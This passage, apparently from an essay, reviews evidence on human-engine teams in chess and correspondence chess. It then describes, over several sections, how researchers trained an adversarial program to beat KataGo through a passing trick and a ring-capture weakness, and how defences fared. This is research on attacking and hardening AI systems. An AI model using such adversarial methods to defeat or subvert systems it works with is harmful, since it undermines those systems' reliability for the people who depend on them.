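Stockfish 4, which had just appeared, served as the judge. It searched every position to a depth of 19 half-moves, rarely taking more than 20 seconds. Regan then ranked the performances in three ways:

- by how often the player chose the same move as Stockfish
- by the average loss in evaluation per move
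- by the same average, scaled down in positions where one side was already ahead

The scaling corrects for people's known tendency to make larger errors, as measured by an engine, when one side is already ahead. Engines show this tendency slightly less. Regan left out positions where either side was more than three pawns ahead.

Teams took 8 of the top 10 places in the first ranking, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. With equal numbers of teams and engines, chance would give teams about 50 of the top 100, with a standard deviation of 5, so the difference is far too large to be luck. Teams did slightly worse than engines on the two error measures, though.

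These results are compatible because a team can match the judge's moves more often than an engine does and still make slightly larger errors overall. Suppose a team matches the judge on 65% of its moves and loses an average of 0.10 pawns on the others. Its average loss over all moves is 0.035 pawns. An engine that matches on only 60% but loses 0.08 pawns on the others has an average loss of 0.032. The teams' agreement with the judge was probably high partly because many of them consulted several engines. A move that three engines rate highly is more likely to be chosen by a fourth, whether or not the person has added any chess judgment.

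Regan traces the teams' weaker showing on errors to the CEGT matches, where engines did much better than in the computer championships. The CEGT engines had two hours for 40 moves and an hour for the next 20, an average of three minutes a move, compared with 75 seconds to two minutes in the freestyle events. That difference is worth roughly 30 to 60 rating points by the Komodo formula for engines' gains from extra time. In a fair comparison, with equal time and hardware, the teams might well do better than the engines on errors too.

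The choice of engine to judge the moves is another difficulty, and the main reason Regan did the study twice. His first version, from 2010, used Rybka 3. Many of the freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which may be why their moves matched Rybka 3's choices. The second version used Stockfish, which is a more independent judge because only its predecessor, Glaurung, existed in 2005–2008.

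Stockfish 4 also spent less time on each move than the players had. Regan argues that even if it misses most errors, it can still show which of two groups makes more of them. That defence works if it misses errors by teams and engines equally often. But if a person rightly overruled an engine in a position that Stockfish 4 also misjudged, the study counted the good move as an error. This biases the comparison against teams in the positions where a person can help most.

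When Regan added engine performances from the five years after the last freestyle event, teams kept their lead in matching the judge's moves. In the ranking by errors, their share of the top places moved closer to their share of the entries. He considers the comparison biased against the teams because it includes engines up to five years newer. It suggests that teams in 2008 played at a level that engines alone took some years to reach, though the mix of events also affects this result.

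### A model team of Maia and Leela

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced the person in the team with a program, which let them replay the same games with a different decision-maker, a comparison that isn't possible in tournaments. The team paired Maia, a network that imitates human moves, at a rating of about 1900, with a Leela network of nearly the same strength, and neither searched ahead. If the two agreed on a move, the team played it. Otherwise a "manager" decided, as in 3-Hirn. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish, starting from 500 openings with both colours.

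The researchers tried several managers. The simplest tossed a coin. Another, a newer version of Stockfish, evaluated both proposed moves and picked the one it rated higher. A third was a network trained on the outcomes of games. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed during its training, the researchers played the game on from each proposal and recorded which turned out better. The network was given only the position, not the proposed moves, and predicted which partner to trust.

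Finally, an "oracle" tried both moves against the actual opponent before choosing. It continued each line with the better of the two partners and picked the move that led to the better result. Nobody could do this in a real game, but it shows roughly how much the two partners could achieve with nearly perfect choices.

| Who chose when Maia and Leela disagreed | Team's score | Approximate gain over Maia alone |
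|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Leela alone) | 35.2% | — |
| Nobody (Maia alone) | 40.0% | — |
| A coin | between the two | none |
| Stockfish, searching one half-move | 47.8% | 55 Elo points |
| Stockfish, best result with deeper search | 50.1% | 71 points |
| The trained network | 54.4% | 101 points |
| The oracle | 79.9% | 311 points |

The coin did no better here than in Althöfer's experiment. More surprisingly, Stockfish at its deepest setting only brought the team level with its opponent as manager, though it would have scored 94% against the same opponent playing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge". Stockfish rates a move by what a strong player could do afterwards, but Maia or Leela had to find most of the moves that followed.

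The trained network did better because it had learned which partner to choose in which positions. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for signs that it was predicting the two moves and found none. It had learned some chess, though, and attended more to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to others. They also tried to explain its choices by familiar features of a position, such as material or the safety of the king. No single feature explained much, and a manager that used a simple weighted sum of features always chose the same partner. If people choose in a similar way, a good freestyle player may be unable to say exactly when to distrust an engine.

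The experiment is most relevant to the present when the partners are unequal. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same, replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks, and strengthened the opponent to match. Both Stockfish and the trained network still made the team better than Leela alone at the smallest difference in strength, but neither did at the two larger differences.

Even then, the oracle kept finding large gains while rarely choosing Maia's move. So moves from Maia, the weaker partner, could still help, but only in a few important positions that no practical manager could identify. Some of the oracle's advantage surely came from seeing how this particular opponent would reply, so its score overstates what better judgment could achieve.

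Unlike a person, Maia also can't ask Leela to look again at a move, notice a fortress or spend ten minutes on one decision. Real teams could use their weaker member in more ways than this model allows, and Shoresh and Loewenstein acknowledge that the old freestyle teams probably used more sophisticated methods.

### When people stopped helping

Freestyle events continued for some years after the PAL/CSS series, and the clearest evidence from this later period comes from two tournaments on the Infinity Chess server. A team called Intagrand won the first, Freestyle Battle 2014. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that teams won 53 games there and engines playing alone won 42, and he concluded that the best chess player alive was a human-machine team.

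That margin is narrow. Even if all 95 decisive games had been between a team and an engine, two equally strong sides would produce a split at least as lopsided about three times in ten. If some games were not between a team and an engine, the totals also depend on how many teams and engines entered. In the server's 2017 event, the Ultimate Challenge, an engine entry called Zor finished ahead of every team. Teams no longer had the clear advantage that many had expected them to keep, though one tournament doesn't prove that people had become useless.

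People who think the partnership lasted longer can cite the 2014 result and the strength of the best freestyle players, who had years of practice and knew their engines well. The economist Tyler Cowen made freestyle teams a central example in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, which drew on Regan's earlier data. But later that year he wrote on his blog that the turning point might be approaching.

Sceptics think teams lost their advantage over engines earlier. They argue that by then a team could have gained more by spending money on faster hardware than by listening to its human member, and that freestyle results rarely distinguish the effect of hardware from that of the human. Regan's error figures partly support this view, since engines with somewhat more time already did slightly better than teams in 2005–2008.

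The evidence fits a gradual decline in the teams' advantage over engines alone better than a sudden end. With equal time and hardware, teams probably had a real advantage in 2005 and at most a small one by 2014. Since 2017, there has been no good evidence of an advantage in games lasting a few hours. People still help before the game by choosing the hardware, engine settings and openings, but entries listed as engines alone benefit from that work too.

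The decline came partly because engines got better at what people used to contribute. Althöfer's choices gave the programs a plan in quiet positions, where they had none. In late 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero showed that a network trained on games against itself could judge such positions extremely well. Leela used the same approach, and Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions in 2020.

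A person's objections also lose value as an engine improves, even if the person's judgment stays the same. Suppose an engine chooses a bad move in 10% of positions, and its human partner notices half of these mistakes but wrongly objects to 5% of the good moves. In 1,000 positions, the partner overrules 50 bad moves and 45 good ones, so a little over half of the objections are right. If a newer engine errs in only 1% of positions, the same partner overrules 5 bad moves and about 50 good ones. Only one objection in eleven is right, and following them all does harm unless a correct one gains about ten times as much as a wrong one loses.

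The partner can become more cautious, or have the engine check each objection before acting on it. Both reduce the harm but bring the team closer to just playing the engine's moves.

Top engines draw so many games against each other that a small human contribution would be hard to detect today. If a team drew 90% of its games against an engine, won 6% and lost 4%, it would be about 7 Elo points stronger. Distinguishing that from no difference would take about 1,000 games, or 3,000 hours of the person's time at three hours a game. Nobody has run a test of that size with equal hardware, so a very small human contribution remains possible.

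Go players had little time to try such partnerships before programs became stronger than the best humans. In September 2015, Althöfer hoped that teams of amateurs and programs would beat the best humans before 2020, and that programs alone would do it before 2027. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol six months later. Althöfer still expected teams using commercial programs to surpass the top professionals years before those programs could do so alone, but by 2018 anyone with a good graphics card could run a free program stronger than any professional.

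## Correspondence chess with engines allowed

Correspondence players use the same engines as freestyle teams, but they have days for each move. They can let an engine run overnight, rerun it on a move it rejected, and study earlier games with similar pawn structures. If people can still improve on an engine's play, they should be able to do so in correspondence chess, but the players disagree about whether they do.

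### Nickel's match against six engines

In 2003 the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel started six games at once against six engines. The organisers gave the engines the names of planets to hide their identities. Nickel could use engines too. Among other things, he wanted to find out how far someone would get as a "postman", the players' term for a correspondence player who simply passes on a computer's moves.

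Nickel aimed to score at least 4–2, and some people expected him to win 5–1 or even 6–0. In early 2005 he reported in *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence chess lives") that he was losing 3½–1½ with one game unfinished. He won that game. According to a comment on the Chessgames.com page *Neptune (Computer)*, Nickel lost to Hiarcs 9 and Deep Fritz 8, drew with Junior 8, Tiger 15 and The King 3.23, and beat Shredder, so the engines won the match 3½–2½.

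That score corresponds to a gap of about 60 rating points, but six games are far too few to establish one. Nickel gave several reasons for the result. The games took much more work than he had expected, and he was playing them alongside about 25 other correspondence games and a full-time job. He had also set himself a target that required wins, so he avoided drawish positions and took unjustified risks. He thought a less ambitious player would have been more likely to win the match. None of the games reached a complicated endgame, where people supposedly had their best chances.

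The match also didn't answer the question about postmen, casual players who trust the machine and do nothing else. The Chessgames.com commenter recalled that the engines had 24 hours a move and had to play their first choice. According to Nickel, the rules were vague about what the operators could do, and he had wanted them to use their own chess knowledge to get the best out of the programs. Each operator also had only one game to look after, so none of them resembled a postman.

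### Nickel and Adams against Hydra

Nickel did much better against the purpose-built machine Hydra. They began two games in September 2004, with 20 days on the clock for each side plus two days per move. In the first, according to his notes, Nickel pushed a pawn deep into the position in front of Hydra's king, traded queens, and put a knight in the centre, where Hydra could not drive it away. Hydra resigned in March 2005.

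According to Nickel's notes, Hydra's side offered a draw on move 39 of the second game, in a level endgame, and he refused because spectators of an exhibition game would want to see the rest. Hydra then made a pawn move that left its position harder to defend, and on move 42 it moved its king the wrong way, when one other king move would still have drawn. Hydra officially lost on time, in a position that was already lost. After a third game, Nickel won the match 2½–½, according to the Chessgames.com page *Arno Nickel*.

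Michael Adams played Hydra in London in June 2005, without engine help and at normal tournament speed. He lost 5½–½, and ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) describes his one draw as a clever save in an essentially lost position. Adams had an over-the-board rating of 2741, compared with about 2100 for Nickel.

Under the Elo formula, Nickel's score corresponds to playing 280 points above Hydra, and Adams's to playing about 415 points below it. The difference of almost 700 points can't be attributed to having days per move alone, because Nickel also had engines, which Adams didn't. Nickel wrote that neither a person nor a machine could solve the problems of the first Hydra game alone. He also chose an opening in the second game to surprise Hydra's team. Adams apparently did no special preparation, and he couldn't have practised against a copy of Hydra because it ran on custom hardware.

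Nickel's first two games were also against an earlier version of Hydra, with 16 processors that examined about 40 million positions a second, while Adams faced 32 processors and 200 million. The slower hardware probably didn't make Nickel's task easier. If the older version spent an hour on a move, it examined about 144 billion positions, compared with about 36 billion for the newer one in three minutes. Nickel said that the slower Hydra could calculate much deeper in his games than the faster one would in London. Hydra's program and opening book may also have changed between the matches.

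Two other results suggest that engine help mattered more than days of thought. In the freestyle tournament of 2005, teams with engines knocked Hydra out in games of an hour a side. Nickel also had days per move against the six ordinary engines, but lost. The London match also showed how much he had relied on help. Before the match, he told the correspondence server Chessfriend.com, in an interview published by ChessBase, that Hydra had made positional mistakes against him, so a gifted positional player like Adams might draw the match or even win. Adams couldn't exploit such mistakes on his own in a few hours, if Hydra made them at all. The grandmaster John Nunn concluded that with enough computing power Hydra played very well even in quiet positions.

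To isolate the effect of time, someone would have had to play Hydra at both speeds, with the same help each time or with none. Nobody did, and three games against one opponent and six against another were too few anyway.

### How wins disappeared from the world championship

ICCF's world championship finals offer far more games. A final normally has 17 players who each play every other player once, for a total of 136 games. The standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves, and time beyond the first 20 days on a single move counts double.

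In the final that began in 2009, a quarter of the games still had a winner. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* shows 35 decisive games, three of them by default, and the champion, Marjan Šemrl, won six. Six years later, ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* shows only 13, and three wins were enough for the title. The later finals have so many forfeits that it makes sense to count played wins separately:

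| Final | Began | Games finished | Wins in total | Wins without forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009 | 136 | 35 | 32 |
| 29th | 2015 | 136 | 13 | 13 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 17 | 3 |
| 33rd | 2022 | at least 64 by December 2023 | 9 | probably 0 |
| 34th | December 2024 | about 73 by August 2026 | 0 | 0 |

The champions attribute the draws to everyone now having the same tools. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, says that nearly all finalists have powerful computers and know how to use them, and most have removed inferior openings from their repertoires. When one of them gets a small advantage, the opponent knows how to defend. Edwards looked for an advantage against three opponents who played the Petrov Defence and one who played the Berlin, both known for being solid, but neither he nor anyone else in the field found one.

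### Who lost to Edwards

Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws, according to the table of results. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards says that one of the wins was due to a clerical error. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) says the same, and adds that the other was against a player who had forfeited nearly all his games.

These accounts are consistent. Miroslav Michálek made the clerical error, presumably by entering the wrong move, and in effect gave Edwards a knight for nothing. The player who forfeited was Steffen Bock, who drew three games and lost the other 13. His withdrawal gave almost everyone a point, and without it Edwards would have had one win in 15 games.

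*Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), a blog post by a former correspondence player with the title of senior international master, excludes all 16 of Bock's games and one that Francisco Pessoa resigned in a level position. That leaves 119 of the 136 games, three of them decisive. (The full set also happened to include 119 draws.) Two of the decisive games were decided by one-move blunders, Michálek's and one by Thomas Schwetlick. Only Sergey Osipov's win over Schwetlick resembled an ordinary game of chess. Osipov gave up a rook for a bishop and later won the endgame because a passed pawn was too strong.

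Edwards tied with Osipov, Michel Lecroq and Horácio Neto on 9 points. The tiebreak adds up the final scores of the opponents a player beat and half the scores of those he drew with. All four had beaten Bock. Edwards's other win was against Michálek, who scored 8 points, while the others had beaten players who scored 7½. This gave Edwards a tiebreak total of 68.25 to their 68, making him world champion. If Michálek had lost one of the games he drew, Edwards would have lost his lead.

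Edwards still played well enough to avoid losing for two years against strong opponents, and to win the earlier tournaments he needed to reach the final. But his title is almost no evidence of whether he could improve on his engines, because he won it through an opponent's mistake in entering a move and an opponent's withdrawal.

### A final with ten champions

The 33rd final produced even fewer wins. *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023), a TalkChess thread, listed 55 draws and no wins in November 2023. Uski wasn't surprised, "when 17 SF [Stockfish] versions playing". Two other forum members suggested that wins would come only from someone copying a move wrongly or withdrawing. A month later there were nine wins, which another member attributed to the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, on 7 December.

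ICCF's record of one such win, by Olaf Hesse, ends with his queen giving check on move 47. The final ended in 2025 with ten players sharing the title. This would happen if ten players had unfinished games against Dronov, the other six had already drawn with him, and all the remaining games were draws. Two of the ten champions, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba, had drawn their game against each other in 15 moves.

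On 23 August 2026, Tani (2026) wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games in the current final, the 34th, had finished, "unfortunately all in draws". That is about 73 games if the final has 136 in total.

Even so, wins may not have become rarer since the 32nd final, where 3 of 119 games were decisive. At that rate, there would be a 16% chance of 73 draws in a row. At the 29th final's rate, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. The games still in progress are also more likely to have a winner than the finished ones, because players agree to early draws in quiet positions but need a long time to win. The next final should start in 2027, if ICCF can find 17 qualified players willing to play.

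### Lower groups and Chess960

Wins are still more common at lower levels. ICCF lists 4 decisive games out of 21 in one qualifying group that finished in 2025, though one was a loss on time. In another group, it lists 5 wins among the first 18 games to finish. But one player, rated 1654, lost four of those games, and the 13 games without that player produced only one win, by a player rated 2042 against one rated 2323.

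Ratings predict these results poorly. In the first group, a player rated 1818 drew with opponents rated 2401 and 2388. The Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 3% against the stronger of them, equivalent to one draw and no wins in 15 or 20 games. He probably had an engine nearly as good as theirs.

Groups closer to the top increasingly resemble the finals. In ICCF's *WCCC33SF07*, an older semi-final group, the winner won four of 12 games. In ICCF's *WCCC37CT03*, a later group from the Candidates' Tournament, the last stage before the final, the top three players each won one of their 14 games. All three went on to share the 33rd world title. Another member of the TalkChess thread pointed to a qualifying group in which every finished game was a draw, so even a win in the last game would not decide second place.

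ICCF's Veterans World Cup has a weaker field and more wins. In the sixth final, the top four players in the ICCF table won four, three, three and three of their 16 games. In the eighth, the top four won three, three, two and one of their 14. Some of these wins came by forfeit or because the opponent ran out of time.

Wins could remain possible for longer in Chess960 because openings are harder to prepare. Edwards found many of his best ideas before the game had started, and players who find safe ways to draw presumably do the same. The only evidence is indirect. ICCF's first seven Chess960 World Cups, between 2014 and 2022, each had a single winner, but the eighth had two, the ninth eight and the tenth two. Shared titles became common there at about the same time as in ordinary correspondence chess, where three players shared the 31st championship. This suggests that wins are at risk in Chess960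 too, although ties depend on the tiebreak rules as well as on the number of draws.

### Edwards against Osipov

Edwards considers one of his draws the most important game of the 32nd final. According to The Spectator, he spent thousands of hours trying to win it. The game is the best example of what a strong player now tries to do with an engine.

Edwards chose a quiet line of the Vienna Opening because Osipov had once played inaccurately against it. The line also leads to positions where most of the pawns block one another. Neither side can then change much in the next few moves, so an engine's search may find no difference between moves. On move 10, Edwards played a knight move that his engines rated poorly but that he needed for his long-term structure.

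By move 27, Osipov had started to walk his king away from the side where Edwards had more space. Edwards then made a plan with four steps, each of which would force one of Osipov's pawns on the far side of the board to advance by one square:

1. Threaten to open that side with a pawn, so that Osipov would push his a-pawn to a4.
2. Put pressure on Osipov's b-pawn until it moved from b6 to b5.
3. Make it move on to b4.
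4. Make it move on to b3.

With the pawns locked like this, Edwards's king would be safe behind them. He could put both rooks on the g-file and break through with his pawns on the other side. Edwards says this would have won against any defence.

Osipov pushed his a-pawn on move 29 but did not take the second step, pushing his b-pawn to b5, until move 71. In between, Edwards moved his bishop to its most active square and then regrouped his knight, queen and rooks, while Osipov waited. For five consecutive moves, starting on move 52, Osipov only moved his king back and forth between two squares.

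Before move 71, Edwards had last moved a pawn on move 33, and 37 full moves had passed since then without a capture or a pawn move. Under the 50-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 such moves in a row. Advancing the pawn on move 71 restarted the count, but Edwards calculated that the third step would take more than 50 moves. He gave up the plan, traded a pair of pawns on move 79, and created a protected passed pawn. He still had some advantage but could not win, and the players agreed to a draw after 119 moves.

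Edwards ran his engines for five days or more on every move during this manoeuvring. At both low and high depth, they gave the same evaluation to more than ten different moves, and they never proposed his plan. He concludes that the plan was human and that the engines couldn't find it. They did help him work out the best square for each piece.

But we would also expect equal evaluations if the position was a draw and most sensible moves kept it that way. Forty moves of manoeuvring are 80 half-moves, so the search could plausibly have missed something, but the game doesn't show that there was a win to miss. Under the current rules, Osipov's defence held. Edwards credits that defence to Osipov himself, although a player who follows an engine can also move his king back and forth. Edwards's claim that the final breakthrough would have won could be checked by setting up the position he was aiming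 for and having two engines play it out many times.

### What the player contributes

Edwards has better evidence from a 2017 game, played before the final, against Evgeny Lobanov, then Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards made a bishop move that seems to lose a knight. His engines rated it a mistake, even after days of analysis. But four moves later, White can sacrifice the bishop against the king and win by force, and the engines found the win when Edwards gave them that later position. He had published a book on this type of sacrifice and had prepared the bishop move before the game. Lobanov saw the problem only after the bishop had moved, and he lost.

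Here the person found a move that the engine had missed, and the engine could verify it. An engine has to drop most lines early to search the rest deeply, so it may never search far enough into a winning line that begins with an apparent disaster. Edwards calls the computer "a tool to test such ideas, rather than the finder".

Simon Hradecky gives similar examples from his own world championship semi-final in ICCF's *… but they need to use their own brains!!*. One opponent seemed to trust Fritz 8. Hradecky found an endgame that Fritz evaluated incorrectly and steered towards it, and the opponent lost by making the capture that Fritz rated best. In another game, Hradecky noticed that he had examined several options for every future move except one. A quiet queen move at that point won the game, and none of his engines had suggested it. But he also describes a capture that he checked too briefly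 with engines, and that greatly reduced his chances of winning.

Hradecky doubted that money could buy the same success. He estimated that an engine considering four moves at each step needed 4 hours to look 17 half-moves ahead and 64 hours to look 19 ahead. Sixteen times as much computing power would therefore add only two half-moves, so a player with one computer and good ideas wasn't hopelessly behind a player with many computers.

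These examples show that people could improve on engines in correspondence chess until about 2017, but not how often they did. Players tend to publish the games in which overruling the engine worked, and nobody has counted the games in which it did harm. Edwards writes that neural-network engines have transformed correspondence chess, and that patient manoeuvring in fixed positions may be the main hope left for people. Leonardo Ljubičić, who won the 28th championship, also thinks human direction still matters.

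In *Stockfish vs. Stockfish*, a blogger agrees that the player has "a surprising amount of leeway" over the direction of a game. Many moves in a typical position are sound, and a person can choose among them for any reason. But the blogger argues that the choice doesn't affect the result, because Stockfish will defend any sound position. Uri Blass, a regular on TalkChess, also expected players to depart from Stockfish's first choice, but only after checking that Stockfish didn't rate the alternative as a mistake.

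Sceptics attribute the remaining differences between players to hardware and care. Some of their evidence comes from Edwards, whose two servers together examine nearly 100 million positions a second. He says Russian players did badly in a recent team championship mainly because sanctions kept them from obtaining powerful computers. He also insists that computing power didn't decide his own title, and the sceptics would agree, because a wrongly entered move decided it.

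The same players' repeated success could come from chess judgment or from other advantages. Dronov won the 22nd, 27th and 29th championships, and Ljubičić won the 28th and tied for third in the 29th. Luck alone would rarely produce such a record, but a player who had better machines, spent more hours on each game and never entered a wrong move would also keep doing well. Chess judgment and all three of these advantages probably mattered in the years when at least a tenth of games were decisive. In the recent finals, so few games were decisive that there is very little for any of them to explain.

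### The missing comparison

The draws don't show whether people improve on their engines, because draws would be expected either way. Two equally strong engines would play soundly and draw without human help, and two skilled players would also tend to draw even if each added a great deal. Even a clearly better player may not win, because a chess player can often hold a draw from a somewhat worse position. Every finalist combines an engine with an experienced human, so the finals don't show how either would do alone.

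The missing comparison is a novice running the same engine. Edwards invites this test when he dismisses people who believe they could draw with correspondence masters by running Stockfish on a laptop, writing, "Were it so simple, let them prove it." The blogger, who is rated about 2200, predicts that they could. Against a player rated 1200 who had Stockfish approve every move, the blogger would expect virtually no chance of winning from a sound opening. The season before, the blogger had drawn both games against an opponent rated 1650 over the board.

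Those draws, and the draws by low-rated players in ICCF's qualifying groups, make the prediction plausible, but they aren't a proper test of it. Nobody recorded which engines the weaker players used, how long they ran them, or whether they played the moves the engines recommended. The player rated 1654 who lost four games may not have used an engine. Three operators from Nickel's match later entered ordinary correspondence tournaments and scored about 50% in 30 games, but Nickel didn't know which programs they used or how they used them.

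A fair test would give a correspondence grandmaster and a novice identical computers, engines and opening books. The novice would always play the engine's first choice after a fixed time, and software would send both players' moves to prevent clerical errors. Both would face the same opponents, who wouldn't know which one they were playing. If the grandmaster did better, the difference couldn't be due to hardware or clerical errors.

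The test would need many games. Suppose that the grandmaster's judgment adds one win in every 40 games and never causes a loss, which would make the team about 9 Elo points stronger. Six wins without a loss would be fairly convincing, since two equal players would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. Getting six wins would take about 240 games, or almost two complete finals. The organisers could shorten the test by using lopsided openings, as Pohl does for engines. These openings would also give a player more chances to show any real understanding that the engine lacks.

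## Beating an engine by finding its weak spots

Besides choosing better moves, people can use time, numbers and engines to look for positions that an engine handles badly, and then steer the game there. This doesn't require playing better than the engine in general. Nickel's fortress against Hydra and Hradecky's endgame against Fritz 8 were small examples. The most successful search of this kind was against a Go program, and another program did most of the searching.

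### Fortresses and closed positions

Chess players have long known to look for an engine's weak spots in blocked positions, where its search finds little difference between moves. Edwards aimed for such a position against Osipov.

In 2017, an institute founded by the mathematician Roger Penrose published a chess position that is an extreme case. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's four pawns, an advantage worth almost thirty pawns. But Black's own pawns shut in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so they can't attack White's king and pawns, which stand on light squares. White only has to keep moving the king between light squares and avoid capturing a rook, because that would let Black's pieces out. After 50 moves like this, the game is a draw.

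Engines of the time showed a winning advantage for Black. An engine would have to look 100 half-moves ahead to find the draw by search alone, while a person can see it in a minute or two. Current engines probably do somewhat better. Stockfish now shrinks its evaluation towards zero as moves go by without a capture or a pawn move, but this doesn't mean it recognises the fortress at the start. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a team of AlphaZero versions, trained to play differently from one another, could solve Penrose's positions and twice as many hard puzzles as AlphaZero alone. No well-known count exists of how often the latest engines still misjudge fortresses in real games.

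A fortress normally earns only a draw. To win, the person needs the engine to make a mistake while trying to avoid that draw. Hikaru Nakamura won this way in a 2008 blitz game against Rybka, then the strongest engine. He locked the position, let Rybka get ahead in material, and moved his pieces back and forth. Rybka rated its own position as better, so it opened the position to avoid the approaching 50-move draw. This was a blunder, and Nakamura won after 271 moves. There is no well-known comparable win against a current engine at full strength.

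Go programs have similar blind spots. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a hand-built position that Black can win by following a simple rule, which is to connect two groups whenever White plays between them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to download at the time, played itself from this position and lost 40% of its games as Black. But no sensible opponent would let such a position arise, and a weakness is only useful to someone who can reach it from the start of a game.

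### Training a program to beat KataGo

Like AlphaZero and Leela, KataGo learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with search. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network, called the adversary, in nearly the same way, but with two changes. First, it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict what KataGo would actually play, rather than assuming it would find the best reply. For this, the researchers had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't need to see its weights.

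An untrained network would lose every game against KataGo at full strength and learn very little. The adversary therefore started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a later one each time it won often enough. After it reached the newest version, it kept playing that network as KataGo was given more and more search.

The first adversary won on a technicality. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo seemed far ahead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points under the rules used for computer Go. It won more than 99% of its games this way with about 0.13% as much training as KataGo. Wang and colleagues stopped the trick completely by adding a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, then trained a new adversary against the repaired program.

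The second adversary found a weakness in how KataGo judges groups of stones. In Go, adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures it by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary starts with poor moves and leaves a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join up in a ring, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A person who has played for a few months might see the danger and save the ring, usually by capturing the stones inside it. KataGo typically puts its winning chances above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

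David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. If the group forms a ring, the information would travel around it repeatedly, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe even when it isn't. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they broke the ring by changing a stone or two. The rest of the position stayed almost the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.

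The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original version with 4,096 visits, which is already far stronger than any person. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on a fast home computer.

The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to an Elo rating about 620 points higher than KataGo's. But when Wang and colleagues let the public play the adversary on the Go server KGS, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games. No single rating scale can describe these results, because KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners beat the adversary.

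Extra search helped KataGo. Going from 4,096 to 10 million visits, about 11 doublings, lowered the adversary's results by roughly 460 points, or about 40 per doubling. That gain is useful but may not be enough to remove the weakness. When Wang and colleagues took five positions from games in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win and let it search each one for a billion visits, it chose a losing move every time.

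### A person learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then tried its method himself, without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. He also won after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start, although a professional with nine extra stones would practically never lose to anyone.

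To use the method, Pelrine first places a small group of stones for the program to surround, then surrounds the ring the program forms. He has to secure the capture before the program detects the threat, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He told the Financial Times, as quoted by Mezha.Media, that learning the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult."

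The strategy also works against programs that the adversary never trained on. According to the project's page *Human games*, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when it used 4,096 visits. The adversary won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, partly because it kept predicting KataGo's replies. Pelrine did much better because he understood the strategy and could adapt it. Other people have since used it against several more programs, including ones whose code isn't public.

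A program therefore found a winning method that people had missed in three years of playing and analysing with KataGo. But in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, started by RobertJasiek, Wu writes that people had already noticed the underlying weakness, the misjudged rings, in 2020 or 2021, and that he had tested other programs and found the same mistake. Wang and colleagues didn't know this when they trained the adversary, and nobody knew that a player could produce a ring in almost every game. Producing the ring was the hard part, and the adversary's games showed how to do it.

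### Three attempts to repair it

From December 2022, Wu had a small share of KataGo's training games start from positions with rings. He spent hours choosing these positions and adding similar ones with a different correct verdict. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the latest network using 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

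In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the others ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of the convolutional neural networks used by KataGo and its rivals. Wu had argued that the mistake was built into convolutional networks, so a transformer might not make it.

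The new program won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness. The table gives the results of the adversaries that did best with large amounts of search:

| Program under attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
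| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings for longer | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings for longer still | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | — | 78% at 65,536 |

The rise from 2023 to 2024 doesn't mean the defence was getting worse, because the researchers trained a new adversary each time and the newer ones built on earlier attacks. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network, including the training it inherited from its predecessors, used 9% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

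After the nine rounds, the final version of KataGo beat every adversary it had already faced, usually with ease. Another new adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, still won 81% of its games at 512 visits, with less than 5% as much training as KataGo. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had some value.

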